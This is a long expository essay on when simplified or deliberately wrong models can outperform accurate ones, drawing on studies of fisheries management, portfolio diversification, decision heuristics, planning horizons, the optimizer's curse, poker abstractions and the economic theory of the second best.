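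Sometimes the only drawback of detail is the time it takes to process. In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020) study a vehicle that plans a path on a map of small squares, each with some probability of containing an obstacle. To save work, the program merges neighboring squares into larger blocks, and a single setting controls how much detail it keeps. They prove that the path steadily improves as the map becomes finer. In this setting, a program with time to search the finest map should always use it.

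Besides merging states, we can shrink a model by leaving out actions that aren't worth considering. A model of an empty taxi, for example, doesn't need to predict the result of dropping off a passenger. In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) have a program learn which courses of action are likely to achieve their purpose in each situation and model only those. In a simulated taxi task, this significantly improved the program's final performance and reduced the experience it needed. They also derive an upper limit on the loss, which grows with the difference between what the modelled actions are meant to do and what they actually do.

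All of these cases treat the computing budget as fixed. In practice, computation often uses up resources, such as the energy a brain or a small drone needs to process what it sees. *Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) adds a penalty for computation to a standard control problem. An agent tries to stay at a target, as a hummingbird does when it drinks from a flower, while random disturbances push it away. It has only noisy observations of its position. The agent is penalized for being off target, for moving, and for the information it extracts from the observations.

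When the penalty for using information is small, the agent does best with the correct model of its surroundings. As that penalty grows relative to the demands of the task, the best strategy changes abruptly. The agent then uses a model that is wrong about how stable the world is, which makes its estimates less precise but lets it use less information. It compensates with stronger corrections or, in the researchers' words, it "moves more to think less". Many different wrong models give exactly the same total penalty.

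This result is weaker than the opening claim, because the agent with the wrong model tracks its target less closely and comes out ahead only after we subtract a penalty for thinking. It shows that a well-chosen error can be worth having. But we find that error by working out the wrong model's consequences in the true one, which an agent that had only the wrong model couldn't do.

### A fishery where the accurate model won

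A rough solution to an accurate model can also be clearly better. Fisheries managers usually take a simple model of a single species and apply the best, or nearly best, rule for it. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an imperfect solution to a more realistic model would do better, which is almost the same question Simon raised with his two ways to satisfice.

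They compared two standard rules. Under constant escapement, the manager chooses a stock size, catches everything above it, and stops fishing whenever the stock is below it. In a simple one-species model like Boettiger's, this is the best policy or close to it. Under constant mortality, the manager catches the same fraction of the stock every year. This rule usually does somewhat worse in the simple model but avoids years with no fishing.

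The alternative was a policy that a neural network learned by trial and error in the simulated fishery. The network was small, with two layers of 64 units, and training took at most an hour on two ordinary graphics processors. Such a policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, but unlike the standard rules, it can base the catch of each species on the numbers of all the species.

The researchers tested these policies in four simulated fisheries of increasing difficulty. The first had one species, and the others each had three, two that competed with each other and a third that ate both. Each simulation ran for 200 years or until any species fell below 0.05 (normal levels were 0.5 to 1). The score was the total catch, minus a penalty of 100/t if a species collapsed in year t. A collapse in year 10 lowered the score by 10 points, and one in year 100 lowered it by 1 point.

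| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The learned policy rediscovered constant escapement; constant mortality did considerably worse |
| Three species, one fished | All the policies did about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | The learned policy did best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| The same, but one fished species gradually loses half its growth rate | The learned policy did best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |

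In the two hardest fisheries, the learned policy produced larger catches and fewer collapses. Most collapses began with the predator, which nobody fished but which starved when the fleet took too much of its prey. The learned policy reduced fishing when the predator became scarce. The standard rules couldn't do this because they based each species' catch on that species alone. A manager who used constant mortality could prevent most collapses by fishing less every year, but would give up a lot of the catch.

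The simple rules did as well as the learned policy in the second fishery, which has the same three species and equations as the third. The input error was similar in both fisheries, but ignoring two of the species did noticeable harm only when the manager had two catches to coordinate instead of one.

Constant escapement is the optimal policy for one species, but it came last in the two hardest fisheries. A full solution to a simplified model can therefore perform worse in the real situation than a policy that was never optimal in the simplified model. To test whether the result depended on the chosen parameter values, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly changed those of the hardest fishery, typically by up to 20%, then retuned constant escapement and retrained the network each time. The learned policy kept its advantage on average.

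The comparison isn't quite a test of Simon's two options, though, because both sides used the accurate model. In the fisheries with two catches, the researchers tried 51 × 51 = 2,601 versions of each standard rule in the full three-species simulator, ran each version 100 times, and kept the best, rather than calculating the rule from a one-species model. They were therefore comparing simple policies with a flexible one. This makes the result stronger in one respect. A rule calculated from a one-species model could hardly have done better than the best of the 2,601 versions, so the learned policy would very likely have beaten it too.

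But the study didn't test any model between the one-species rules and the full simulator. With only 20 size classes for each species, the three-species fishery would have 20³ = 8,000 states, few enough for dynamic programming. That model would be much less precise than the simulator but would still include the predator. We don't know whether a full solution to it would have matched the learned policy.

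The test conditions also favored the accurate model. The researchers trained and tested the network in the same simulator, with exact counts of every species, so it had a perfect model. Managers set quotas once a year, and an hour of training was enough to find a good policy, so they have far more time than the accurate model needs to beat the simplified one. But real managers would have to estimate the three-species model's 13 parameters from limited data, which could reverse the result even with unlimited computing time.

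## Can a wrong but simple model beat the true one when data are scarce?

A farmer wants to forecast next year's wheat yield from rainfall and sunshine, both of which affect it. Each extra unit of sunshine adds 0.2 tonnes per hectare, but the farmer doesn't know this and has to estimate it from 20 years of records. With so few records, the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, so it is typically off by about that much. Leaving sunshine out of the model amounts to estimating its effect as zero, which is off by only 0.2. On average, the farmer forecasts better with the model that wrongly leaves sunshine out.

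The budget here is data. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the farmer can already calculate the best-fitting numbers in an instant.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the average squared error of an estimate into two parts. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate that many separate samples would give. Variance measures how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next. The average squared error is

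bias² + variance.

If the farmer leaves sunshine out, the bias is 0.2 and the variance is zero, so the error is 0.2² = 0.04. If the farmer estimates its effect, the bias is zero and the variance is 0.3², so the error is 0.09. In general, leaving out a variable that matters improves prediction, on average, when the square of its true coefficient is smaller than the variance of the estimate. In ordinary regression, this holds even if the variables are correlated, as when sunny years tend to be dry.

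If the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, it is closer to the truth than zero is in about half of all samples. But its error can be much larger than the error from using zero, and in about a quarter of samples the estimate is negative, so the farmer would predict a poor harvest in a sunny year.

More data reverse the verdict, because the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of records while the bias stays the same.

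| Years of records | Standard error | Error without sunshine | Error with sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In Boettiger's fishery, the model that led to the better decision made worse forecasts. Here the simpler model makes better forecasts, even though it is wrong about what affects the harvest. The fuller model includes the right variables, but its estimated coefficients are inaccurate. A farmer who knew the coefficient of 0.2 would do best to use the fuller model.

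The farmer can't check the condition directly, because it depends on the unknown coefficient. The usual substitute is cross-validation, which means fitting each model to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. In 1952, Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best return for the risk. The method requires the expected return of every asset, the variance of its returns, and the covariance of every pair. For 25 assets, that is 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates. The 1/N rule, which puts an equal share in each asset, requires no estimates.

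DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the 14 was consistently better. *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft, describes the test in detail. Each month, the researchers fitted the models to the previous 120 months of returns and recorded each portfolio's return in the next month. The table gives some of the draft's Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of the returns.

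| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized from the previous 120 months | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the American stock market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| Stock indexes of several countries | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| American stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The hindsight figures overstate what anyone could have achieved, because those portfolios were fitted to the same returns used to score them, including the luck in those returns. But the middle column shows how badly ordinary optimization did with the data an investor would have had.

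In an example from the draft, a small error produces an extreme portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%, the optimizer recommends putting 635% of the money in it, financed by a bet against the second asset (a holding of −535%). That portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility is 26%. With real data, some recommended holdings in a single index exceeded 80,000% of the portfolio.

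According to the draft, errors in the expected returns did much more damage than errors in the covariances. The best of the 14 models by Sharpe ratio ignored expected returns, chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, and didn't allow bets against any asset. It beat equal shares on four of the six reported datasets, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Simplifying the optimization therefore helped considerably, but not enough to clearly beat equal shares.

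DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that ordinary optimization would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. That is 250 and 500 years. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reproduce these figures with a formula. For a large number of assets N, and T months of data, the optimized portfolio achieves about

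√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(T × S²))]

of the best possible Sharpe ratio S. They take S to be 0.144 a month, close to that of the S&P 500 index. With 25 assets and 120 months, the formula gives 27%. Yuan and Zhou assume that equal shares achieve 85%, which optimization matches only after about 3,200 months.

If equal shares achieved only 50% of the best ratio instead of 85%, the same formula would give about 430 months, or 36 years. It gives centuries partly because equal division is already so good. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal division becomes optimal as the number of assets grows if a single factor drives all their returns and the remaining risks average out. They acknowledge that real markets probably don't meet these conditions exactly.

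### The defense of optimization

The best-known objection is that the tests gave the optimizer poor forecasts. Kritzman, Page and Turkington first published it in 2010 and restate it in *In Defense of Optimization* (2025). They say that studies favoring an equal split simply extrapolated five years of returns. After a long slump, an investor doing this would expect stocks to keep losing money. When they used "simple, sensible expectations" instead, optimization did clearly better on new data. They have a commercial interest in the answer, since Kritzman and Turkington have both led a research business at State Street, a financial company.

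This objection is only partly fair to DeMiguel and colleagues, who mainly used ten years of data and found similar results when they used all the data available up to each date. It also partly supports simplification, because replacing a noisy estimate of each asset's return with a plausible assumption accepts some bias to reduce variance. The objection does show that bad estimates of returns are no reason to ignore other information, such as which assets tend to fall together.

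Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that optimization substantially benefits investors with even modest forecasting ability. Few people may have that ability, since most teams in the M6 competition failed to beat a forecast that gave every outcome an equal chance.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison on six datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset, but more strategies than in the original beat them on some. On stocks grouped by size and value, ordinary optimization had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. On industry portfolios, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal shares.

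Which method does better also depends on the measure, so an investor can't rely on either to always do better. Gelmini and Uberti also calculated the guaranteed monthly return that an investor would accept in place of each portfolio. For the stocks grouped by size and value, this was 0.34% for ordinary optimization and 0.80% for equal shares.

Investors can also simplify by choosing from fewer assets. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) choose the number of assets first and then optimize among them. This can exclude assets worth owning, just as the farmer's model omits a variable that affects the harvest, but it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. The smaller portfolios outperformed those that the same methods produced from all the assets.

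### Take-the-best

Psychologists have found similar results with rules that people might use in their heads. Suppose someone has to judge which of two houses sold for more. Under the take-the-best rule, they rank the clues by validity, which is how often a clue points to the right house when two houses differ on it. They then go down the list to the first clue on which the two houses differ, choose the house it favors, and ignore the rest.

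Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. This claim is stronger than saying that simple rules are worth using because they save effort. In their view, people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no effort.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalyzed one of the datasets behind this claim. It covers 22 houses, which make 231 pairs, and gives ten clues about each house, such as living space, age and number of bedrooms. They trained take-the-best and ordinary regression on randomly chosen pairs, tested both on the remaining pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. Take-the-best was more accurate after 20 training pairs, but regression was after 100.

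Regression has to estimate ten weights together and work out how the clues overlap, which is difficult with 20 examples. Take-the-best evaluates each clue separately. The houses also suited the rule unusually well, because the best clue was right every time two houses differed on it and the next best was right 99% of the time. The other clues could add little. If all ten clues had been moderately reliable, stopping at the first would have discarded much more useful information.

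### One number against Google

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the proportion of doctor visits related to flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that uses one number, the most recent proportion on record, as its prediction for this week.

Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* reports that the simple rule was more accurate than Google's program from March 2007 to August 2015. Google's program underestimated the spread of flu in the summer of 2009, when swine flu broke out unexpectedly. Google then made the first of three updates to the program, and closed the service in 2015.

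Google had an enormous number of searches to learn from but far fewer flu seasons, and none of the earlier seasons resembled a summer outbreak. The one-number rule isn't fitted to past seasons, so it can't pick up misleading patterns from them. It is biased, though, because it always lags. If the proportion rises from 2% to 3%, the rule is one point too low that week and catches up the next.

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle doubts that simplicity explains the result and argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse it with adaptability. The objection is serious because a rule that always predicted the average of past years would be just as simple but would have missed the swine flu outbreak too. A complex model can also adapt if it corrects itself with each new figure.

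The rule probably also benefited from its data. The latest count of doctor visits directly measures what the forecaster wants to predict, while searches are an indirect clue. Google's program did worse than a rule anyone could apply for free, but a large model that also used the latest count might not have.

### Planning less far ahead

A decision-maker can also simplify by ignoring the distant future. With a discount factor of γ, a planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 2 for 0.5. A shorter horizon saves computation, and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that it can also improve decisions when the model is learned from limited data.

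Researchers generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. A program estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random moves each. It then found the best policy for the estimated model under various discount factors, and the researchers scored each policy in the true problem with the true factor. On average, the best factor for planning rose with the amount of data but always stayed below 0.65, which is equivalent to looking less than three steps ahead.

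Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could be best. Suppose the program knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. With a discount factor of zero, it takes the largest immediate reward in each state, so errors in the probabilities can't affect its choice. As the factor approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best for some set of probabilities. With more policies in contention, chance patterns in the data are more likely to make a bad one look good.

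They also prove a limit on the loss. Let g be the true discount factor, n the number of observations of each action in each state, and K the number of policies that could be best. If there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

(g − γ)/((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAK/δ)/(2n)].

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when γ = g. The second is the loss from errors in the estimated probabilities, which grows as the program plans further ahead. Collecting more data shrinks the second term, so the best compromise moves toward the true factor.

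The formula is too loose to use for choosing the factor. With g = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, its first term alone is 98, while no policy can earn more than 100 and the average losses in the experiments were below 5. Cross-validation worked better in practice, coming close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data.

The random problems probably favored short planning. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so after a few moves the starting state would hardly have mattered. In a task like Taxi, where the reward comes only at the end of a long trip, a program that planned three steps ahead might never start the trip, because the reward would lie beyond its plan.

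### Reducing the weight instead of discarding

The farmer has a third option, which is to include sunshine but use only a fraction k of its estimated effect. The average squared error is then

(1 − k)² × 0.04 + k² × 0.09.

Setting k = 0 gives the model without sunshine, and k = 1 gives the ordinary estimate. The best fraction is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, which gives an error of 0.028, compared with 0.04 from leaving sunshine out and 0.09 from using the full estimate. With 80 years of records, the best fraction is 0.64 and the error is 0.014, again lower than either alternative.

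Statisticians call this kind of restraint regularization. A common version is ridge regression, which pulls weights toward zero by penalizing large ones. In Bayesian terms, the penalty represents a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the weights are probably small. A larger penalty corresponds to a stronger prior.

Parpart and colleagues use this idea to dispute the claim that ignoring information is an advantage. They begin with tallying, a rule that counts how many clues favor each option. Suppose a forecaster knows which way each clue points but has to estimate how much weight to give it. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero, but the ratios between them approach one. Only these ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit the forecaster just counts clues. Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best in the same way, using a different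 prior that suppresses information about how the clues overlap.

Ordinary regression and the simple rules are therefore opposite ends of one scale. Parpart and colleagues tested points along it on 20 datasets that researchers had used to demonstrate the success of simple rules. A point between the ends gave the best result on all 20 datasets, whether the program trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs.

The tests also suggest why simple rules had looked so good. When the programs were given the direction of every clue in advance, even the regression end of the scale beat tallying. The simple rules won only when the programs also had to estimate the directions from the data. Regression then sometimes gets a direction wrong, as the farmer's estimate does in a quarter of samples.

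Dividing a portfolio equally is an extreme case of the same kind. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that an investor who guards against larger and larger errors in the model ends up with equal shares. It also cites a proof that forbidding bets against assets has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances. This helps explain why the most restricted optimizer did best in the original comparison.

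A mixture of equal and optimized weights can also beat either one alone. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of American stock returns from 13 predictors. Equal weights minimize the variance of the combined error if each forecast's error variance and its covariances with the other errors add up to the same total for every forecast. Their method relied more on optimized weights the further the data were from that condition. For forecasts one month ahead, the mixture beat the historical average even in some cases where equal weights and optimized weights both failed to. For forecasts one or two years ahead, versions of the optimized weights did best. When the researchers added data up to 2024, the mixture still did best one month ahead, but the overall gains were smaller.

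"Less is more" therefore holds when the full model fits a small sample too closely. If the full model has the right prior, and using all the relevant information takes no extra time, effort or money, a model that discards some of it can at best tie on average. However, the decision-maker has to know or estimate the right prior. Parpart and colleagues show that a good setting of the prior existed for each dataset, but they don't show that someone with ten examples could have found it.

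Using any fraction of the estimated sunshine effect between zero and about 0.61 beats leaving sunshine out, so even a rough guess of a quarter or a half would help. A fraction of 0.8 gives an error of 0.059, which is worse than ignoring sunshine. The simple model is still a sensible choice for a farmer who has good reason to think the effect is small and too few records to judge how far to trust the estimate.

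## When does a simplified model, or a more detailed one, make decisions worse?

Suppose a company can choose among 10 equally good projects, and its model estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is $1 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is usually too high, by about $1.5 million on average. With 100 equally good projects, the highest estimate is about $2.5 million too high on average. Any model that leaves things out will give wrong estimates for some options, and choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high.

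### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. But the company can be disappointed without having chosen badly, since it loses nothing by picking one project over another if they are equally good. The table separates disappointment (the chosen option's estimate minus its true value) from outcome error. It covers three options with evenly spaced true values, again with errors of standard deviation 1.

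| Distance between neighboring true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment | Average outcome error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave only 0.22 for a distance of 1. Disappointment is greatest in the first row, where the choice doesn't matter.

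Searching through more options usually increases disappointment but still improves the choice. Suppose the projects' true values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 projects then has an estimate of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, while the best-looking of 100 has an estimate of 3.5 and a true value of 1.8.

Considering more options can make the choice worse if the model's errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose the company has one familiar project, worth 1, which the model values correctly. It also has some speculative projects, each worth 0, which the model values with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With one speculative project, the company wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With 10, it picks one of them 82% of the time, and with 100 it almost always does. Simplified models often have larger errors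 on unfamiliar options, because people build and check them on ordinary cases.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, as the farmer did by using only a fraction of the estimated effect of sunshine. If true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted value is the estimate divided by 1 + σ². A project with an estimate of 3 and a σ of 2 falls to 0.6, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5 falls to 1.2 and becomes the better choice. If σ and the prior are the same for every project, all the estimates shrink in proportion, which removes the average disappointment but doesn't change the choice. When σ differs between projects, as in the example, the adjustment can also improve the choice.

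The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) say that this does remove the curse, but raise the question of where the probabilities come from. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. If 100 estimates have a variance of 5, and the errors are known to have a variance of 4, the true values probably have a variance of about 1. Statisticians call this kind of analysis hierarchical. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and an article published a year later use it.

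This approach still requires knowing how large the errors are. A company can measure the noise in a simulation by running it repeatedly, but that won't reveal an error caused by something the simulation leaves out. For such cases, the slides propose setting a result that would be good enough and choosing the option that tolerates the largest errors and still achieves it. This is a form of Simon's satisficing, and it gives up some expected value for protection against errors of unknown size.

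### Plans that exploit a model's mistakes

The problem is worse for sequences of choices, because a planning program searches a huge number of policies. A policy may look excellent only because it exploits a mistake in the model. For example, a simulated robot may move quickly by using a flaw in the simulated physics. Researchers call this "model exploitation".

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. They prove that this is unavoidable when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, unless the model ranks every policy in the true order or all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. The result holds even among policies that are close to optimal.

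The theorem proves that a wrong ranking exists somewhere, but not that the planner will choose a bad policy because of it. Model B in the first table of this reference valued three actions at 20, 14 and 0, when their true values were 10, 8 and 3. It led to the right choice, but it is exploitable in the same sense. A policy that takes Action 1 with a probability of 71% and Action 3 otherwise is worth 14.2 in Model B, slightly above Action 2's 14, but its true value is 7.97, slightly below Action 2's 8. Someone who takes the best action in Model B never has to compare those two policies.

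Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also consider only large reversals, where the model prefers one policy by more than ε and the truth favors the other by more than ε. They calculate a "safe horizon", the furthest a program can look ahead without any risk of such a reversal. Let δ be the largest error in the transition probabilities for any action in any state, measured as the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

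½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability is safe for 11 steps, and one that misplaces at most 0.01% is safe for 101. Looking about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate. At the safe horizon, each policy's value is off by at most 1, so by the 2e argument the chosen policy earns at most 2 less than the best one. That guarantee is useful when the maximum possible earnings are 101, but weaker when they are 11.

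Looking less far ahead can therefore help, as it did when data were scarce, but it still fails in tasks like Taxi, where the only reward comes late.

Another defense is to penalize uncertainty. Programmers can train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose five models give Plan A values of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and Plan B values of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 25. Plan B has the higher average, 12 against 10. But if the program subtracts one standard deviation from each average, Plan A scores 9.4 and Plan B scores 4.6. A harsher version, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe, treats every poorly understood transition as leading to an inescapable state.

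Comparing the models in an ensemble won't expose a mistake they all make, and they are likely to make the same mistake if they all leave out the same thing. Penalizing uncertainty also keeps the decision-maker in familiar situations, where the data may never reveal the mistake, as happened in Boettiger's forecast trap. Some learning programs are instead designed to treat unfamiliar actions as promising, so that they try those actions and get data on the results. That makes sense in a simulator or a game, where mistakes do little harm, but not for a driver deciding whether a bridge will hold.

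### A more detailed model and a weaker poker strategy

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, found that making a model of poker more detailed can make the resulting strategy worse. They used Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives a private card and bets. The dealer then turns up a shared card, and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

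The researchers computed an equilibrium of each of several simplified versions of the game and tested the resulting strategy in the full game. They measured its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent who knows the strategy could win than if both sides played perfectly. The table shows their results, converted to chips per 100 hands. In every row but the last, the player knows only whether the shared card matches the private one.

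| What the player can tell about the private card | Exploitability if the model simplifies the opponent in the same way | Exploitability if the model leaves the opponent unsimplified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 44 |
| Whether it is a jack | 88 | 25 |
| Whether it is a king | 54 | 14 |
| Exactly what it is | 72 | 11 |
| Exactly what both cards are (the full game) | 0 | 0 |

A player who can recognize kings but can't tell jacks from queens can lose up to 54 chips. If the model lets both players tell all three cards apart, the maximum loss rises to 72, even though the second model contains everything in the first. Waugh and colleagues found that even the best equilibrium of the more detailed game was worse than the one they had computed for the simpler game, so the increase wasn't due to an unlucky choice among several equilibria.

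This happens because the real opponent can make choices that the model leaves out. A smaller game from the same paper shows this. The player chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses a, b, c or d at the same time. The table gives the player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model includes only the player's choice B and the opponent's choice c. The player has to choose B and expects to win 5, which is also the least that B can win in the full game. If we add A to the model, A seems to win 8 against c, so the player switches to A. The real opponent can then choose d, and the player wins nothing. Adding A made the decision worse because it let the player exploit a weakness that only the model's opponent has, the inability to choose d.

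Adding one of the opponent's real options to a model can also make the player's decisions worse. In a model with A, B, a and b, the player can guarantee 7 by choosing B at least 62.5% of the time, and any strategy that does this wins at least 3.75 on average in the full game. If we add c, which is good for the opponent when the player chooses B, the player chooses B 54.5% of the time in the model's only equilibrium. That strategy guarantees an average of only 3.27 in the full game, because the model still leaves out d, the option that makes A so risky.

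Waugh and colleagues prove that extra detail about the player's own position can't do this kind of harm if the model keeps all of the opponent's options. Each added detail gives the player more strategies to choose from, so the best result they can guarantee can't get worse. This is why the right-hand column of the poker table falls in every row where the left-hand column jumps. A player who can't see their own private card until the shared card appears, but has a full model of the opponent, can lose at most 44 chips. With a full model of their own cards and the fourth row's simplified model of the opponent, they can lose 98. But large games usually can't be solved unless both sides are simplified.

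The results for bet sizes were just as uneven. In a version of the game with 12 possible bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in, a strategy from a model that allowed only all-in bets could lose up to 24 chips per 100 hands. Adding pot-sized bets to the model raised the maximum loss to 37. Also adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot lowered it to 9.

Programs that use finer abstractions still usually play better. Waugh and colleagues report that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest simplified game won the annual computer poker competition each year. This is consistent with their experiments because exploitability measures losses to an opponent who knows the strategy and responds perfectly. Competing programs don't know each other's strategies, and many use similar abstractions.

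In 2014, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm reduced this danger by publishing a method for simplifying games of this kind with a limit on how much a player could gain by departing from the resulting strategy. The limit depends on how much the merged situations differ in their payoffs and probabilities. Adding detail to the model can still make the strategy more exploitable, but only up to that limit.

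Programs also stopped relying on a single abstraction for the whole game. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Sandholm developed, used a coarse model to compute a strategy for the whole game in advance. During play, it computed a much more detailed solution for the position it had reached, including the exact size of the opponent's bet. It beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

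This "re-solving" is harder in poker than in chess, because the best play in one position depends on what the opponent could have done earlier with other cards. A program that ignores this can end up with a worse strategy than the one it started with. Safe versions therefore require that the new strategy give the opponent no more reason to enter that position than the old one did, whatever cards they hold. A single hand reaches only a tiny part of the game, so re-solving focuses computation on the part that matters most.

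### The theory of the second best

Economists have a general theory of why partial improvements can make things worse. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), this result seems to have shocked economists, who had thought it worthwhile to meet the conditions wherever possible.

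A polluting monopoly is a simple example. Suppose the price that buyers will pay starts at $20 a tonne and falls by $1 with each extra tonne. Each tonne costs $4 to make and does $6 of harm through pollution. The ideal economy would have both competition, which brings the price down to the producers' costs, and a tax of $6 a tonne, which makes producers pay for the harm. The table gives the total benefit to society after subtracting production costs and the harm from pollution.

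| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | $48 | $37.50 |
| Competition | $32 | $50 |

Introducing both competition and a pollution tax is best, but introducing only one is worse than introducing neither. A monopoly limits its output to keep the price high, which also limits the pollution. It produces 8 tonnes, when the ideal is 10. Competition alone raises output to 16 tonnes, and a tax alone reduces it to 5.

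Improving a model one detail at a time can also make decisions worse. Suppose a driver's map gives 30 minutes for the highway and 32 for a back road. It omits a 10-minute traffic jam on the highway and a 13-minute delay for roadworks on the back road, so the true times are 40 and 45. The driver correctly takes the highway. If the driver learns only about the traffic jam, the times appear to be 40 and 32, and the driver takes the back road, which is actually 5 minutes slower.

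*The Epistemology of Second Best*, a law review essay, argues along these lines that more knowledge won't necessarily lead to better decisions, even if it is free to acquire and use. That is true in a particular case and for people who use information imperfectly. But a driver with accurate beliefs about how often each road has delays would allow for a possible delay on the back road too. That driver can still be unlucky, but free information can't make their decisions worse on average. Decisions can get worse when someone corrects one part of a model and treats the rest as exact.

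Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is also narrower than the slogan. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) explains that the theorem applies to problems of maximizing something under a limit, in economics or elsewhere, but only if several quantities compete with each other and their effects interact. According to the theorem, when something prevents the ideal balance between two of these quantities, the ideal balance between the others is generally no longer best.

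Wiens applies this to political ideals. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance of freedom and security, it shouldn't necessarily aim for the ideal balance of freedom and equality. The paper's worked example doesn't really test this claim, because its two ideal balances reduce to the same equation, so a society that misses one can't achieve the other.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, gives an example that does work. Someone wants the best mix of apples, bananas and cherries, each of which is more valuable in combination with the others. The ideal mix has equal amounts of bananas and cherries and a value of 1.218. If a further restriction rules out the ideal balance between apples and cherries, the best remaining mix has about 50% more cherries than bananas and a value of 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, lowers the value to 1.097,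 a loss of only about 1%. The theorem doesn't determine how large the loss will be, and in the monopoly example it was much larger.

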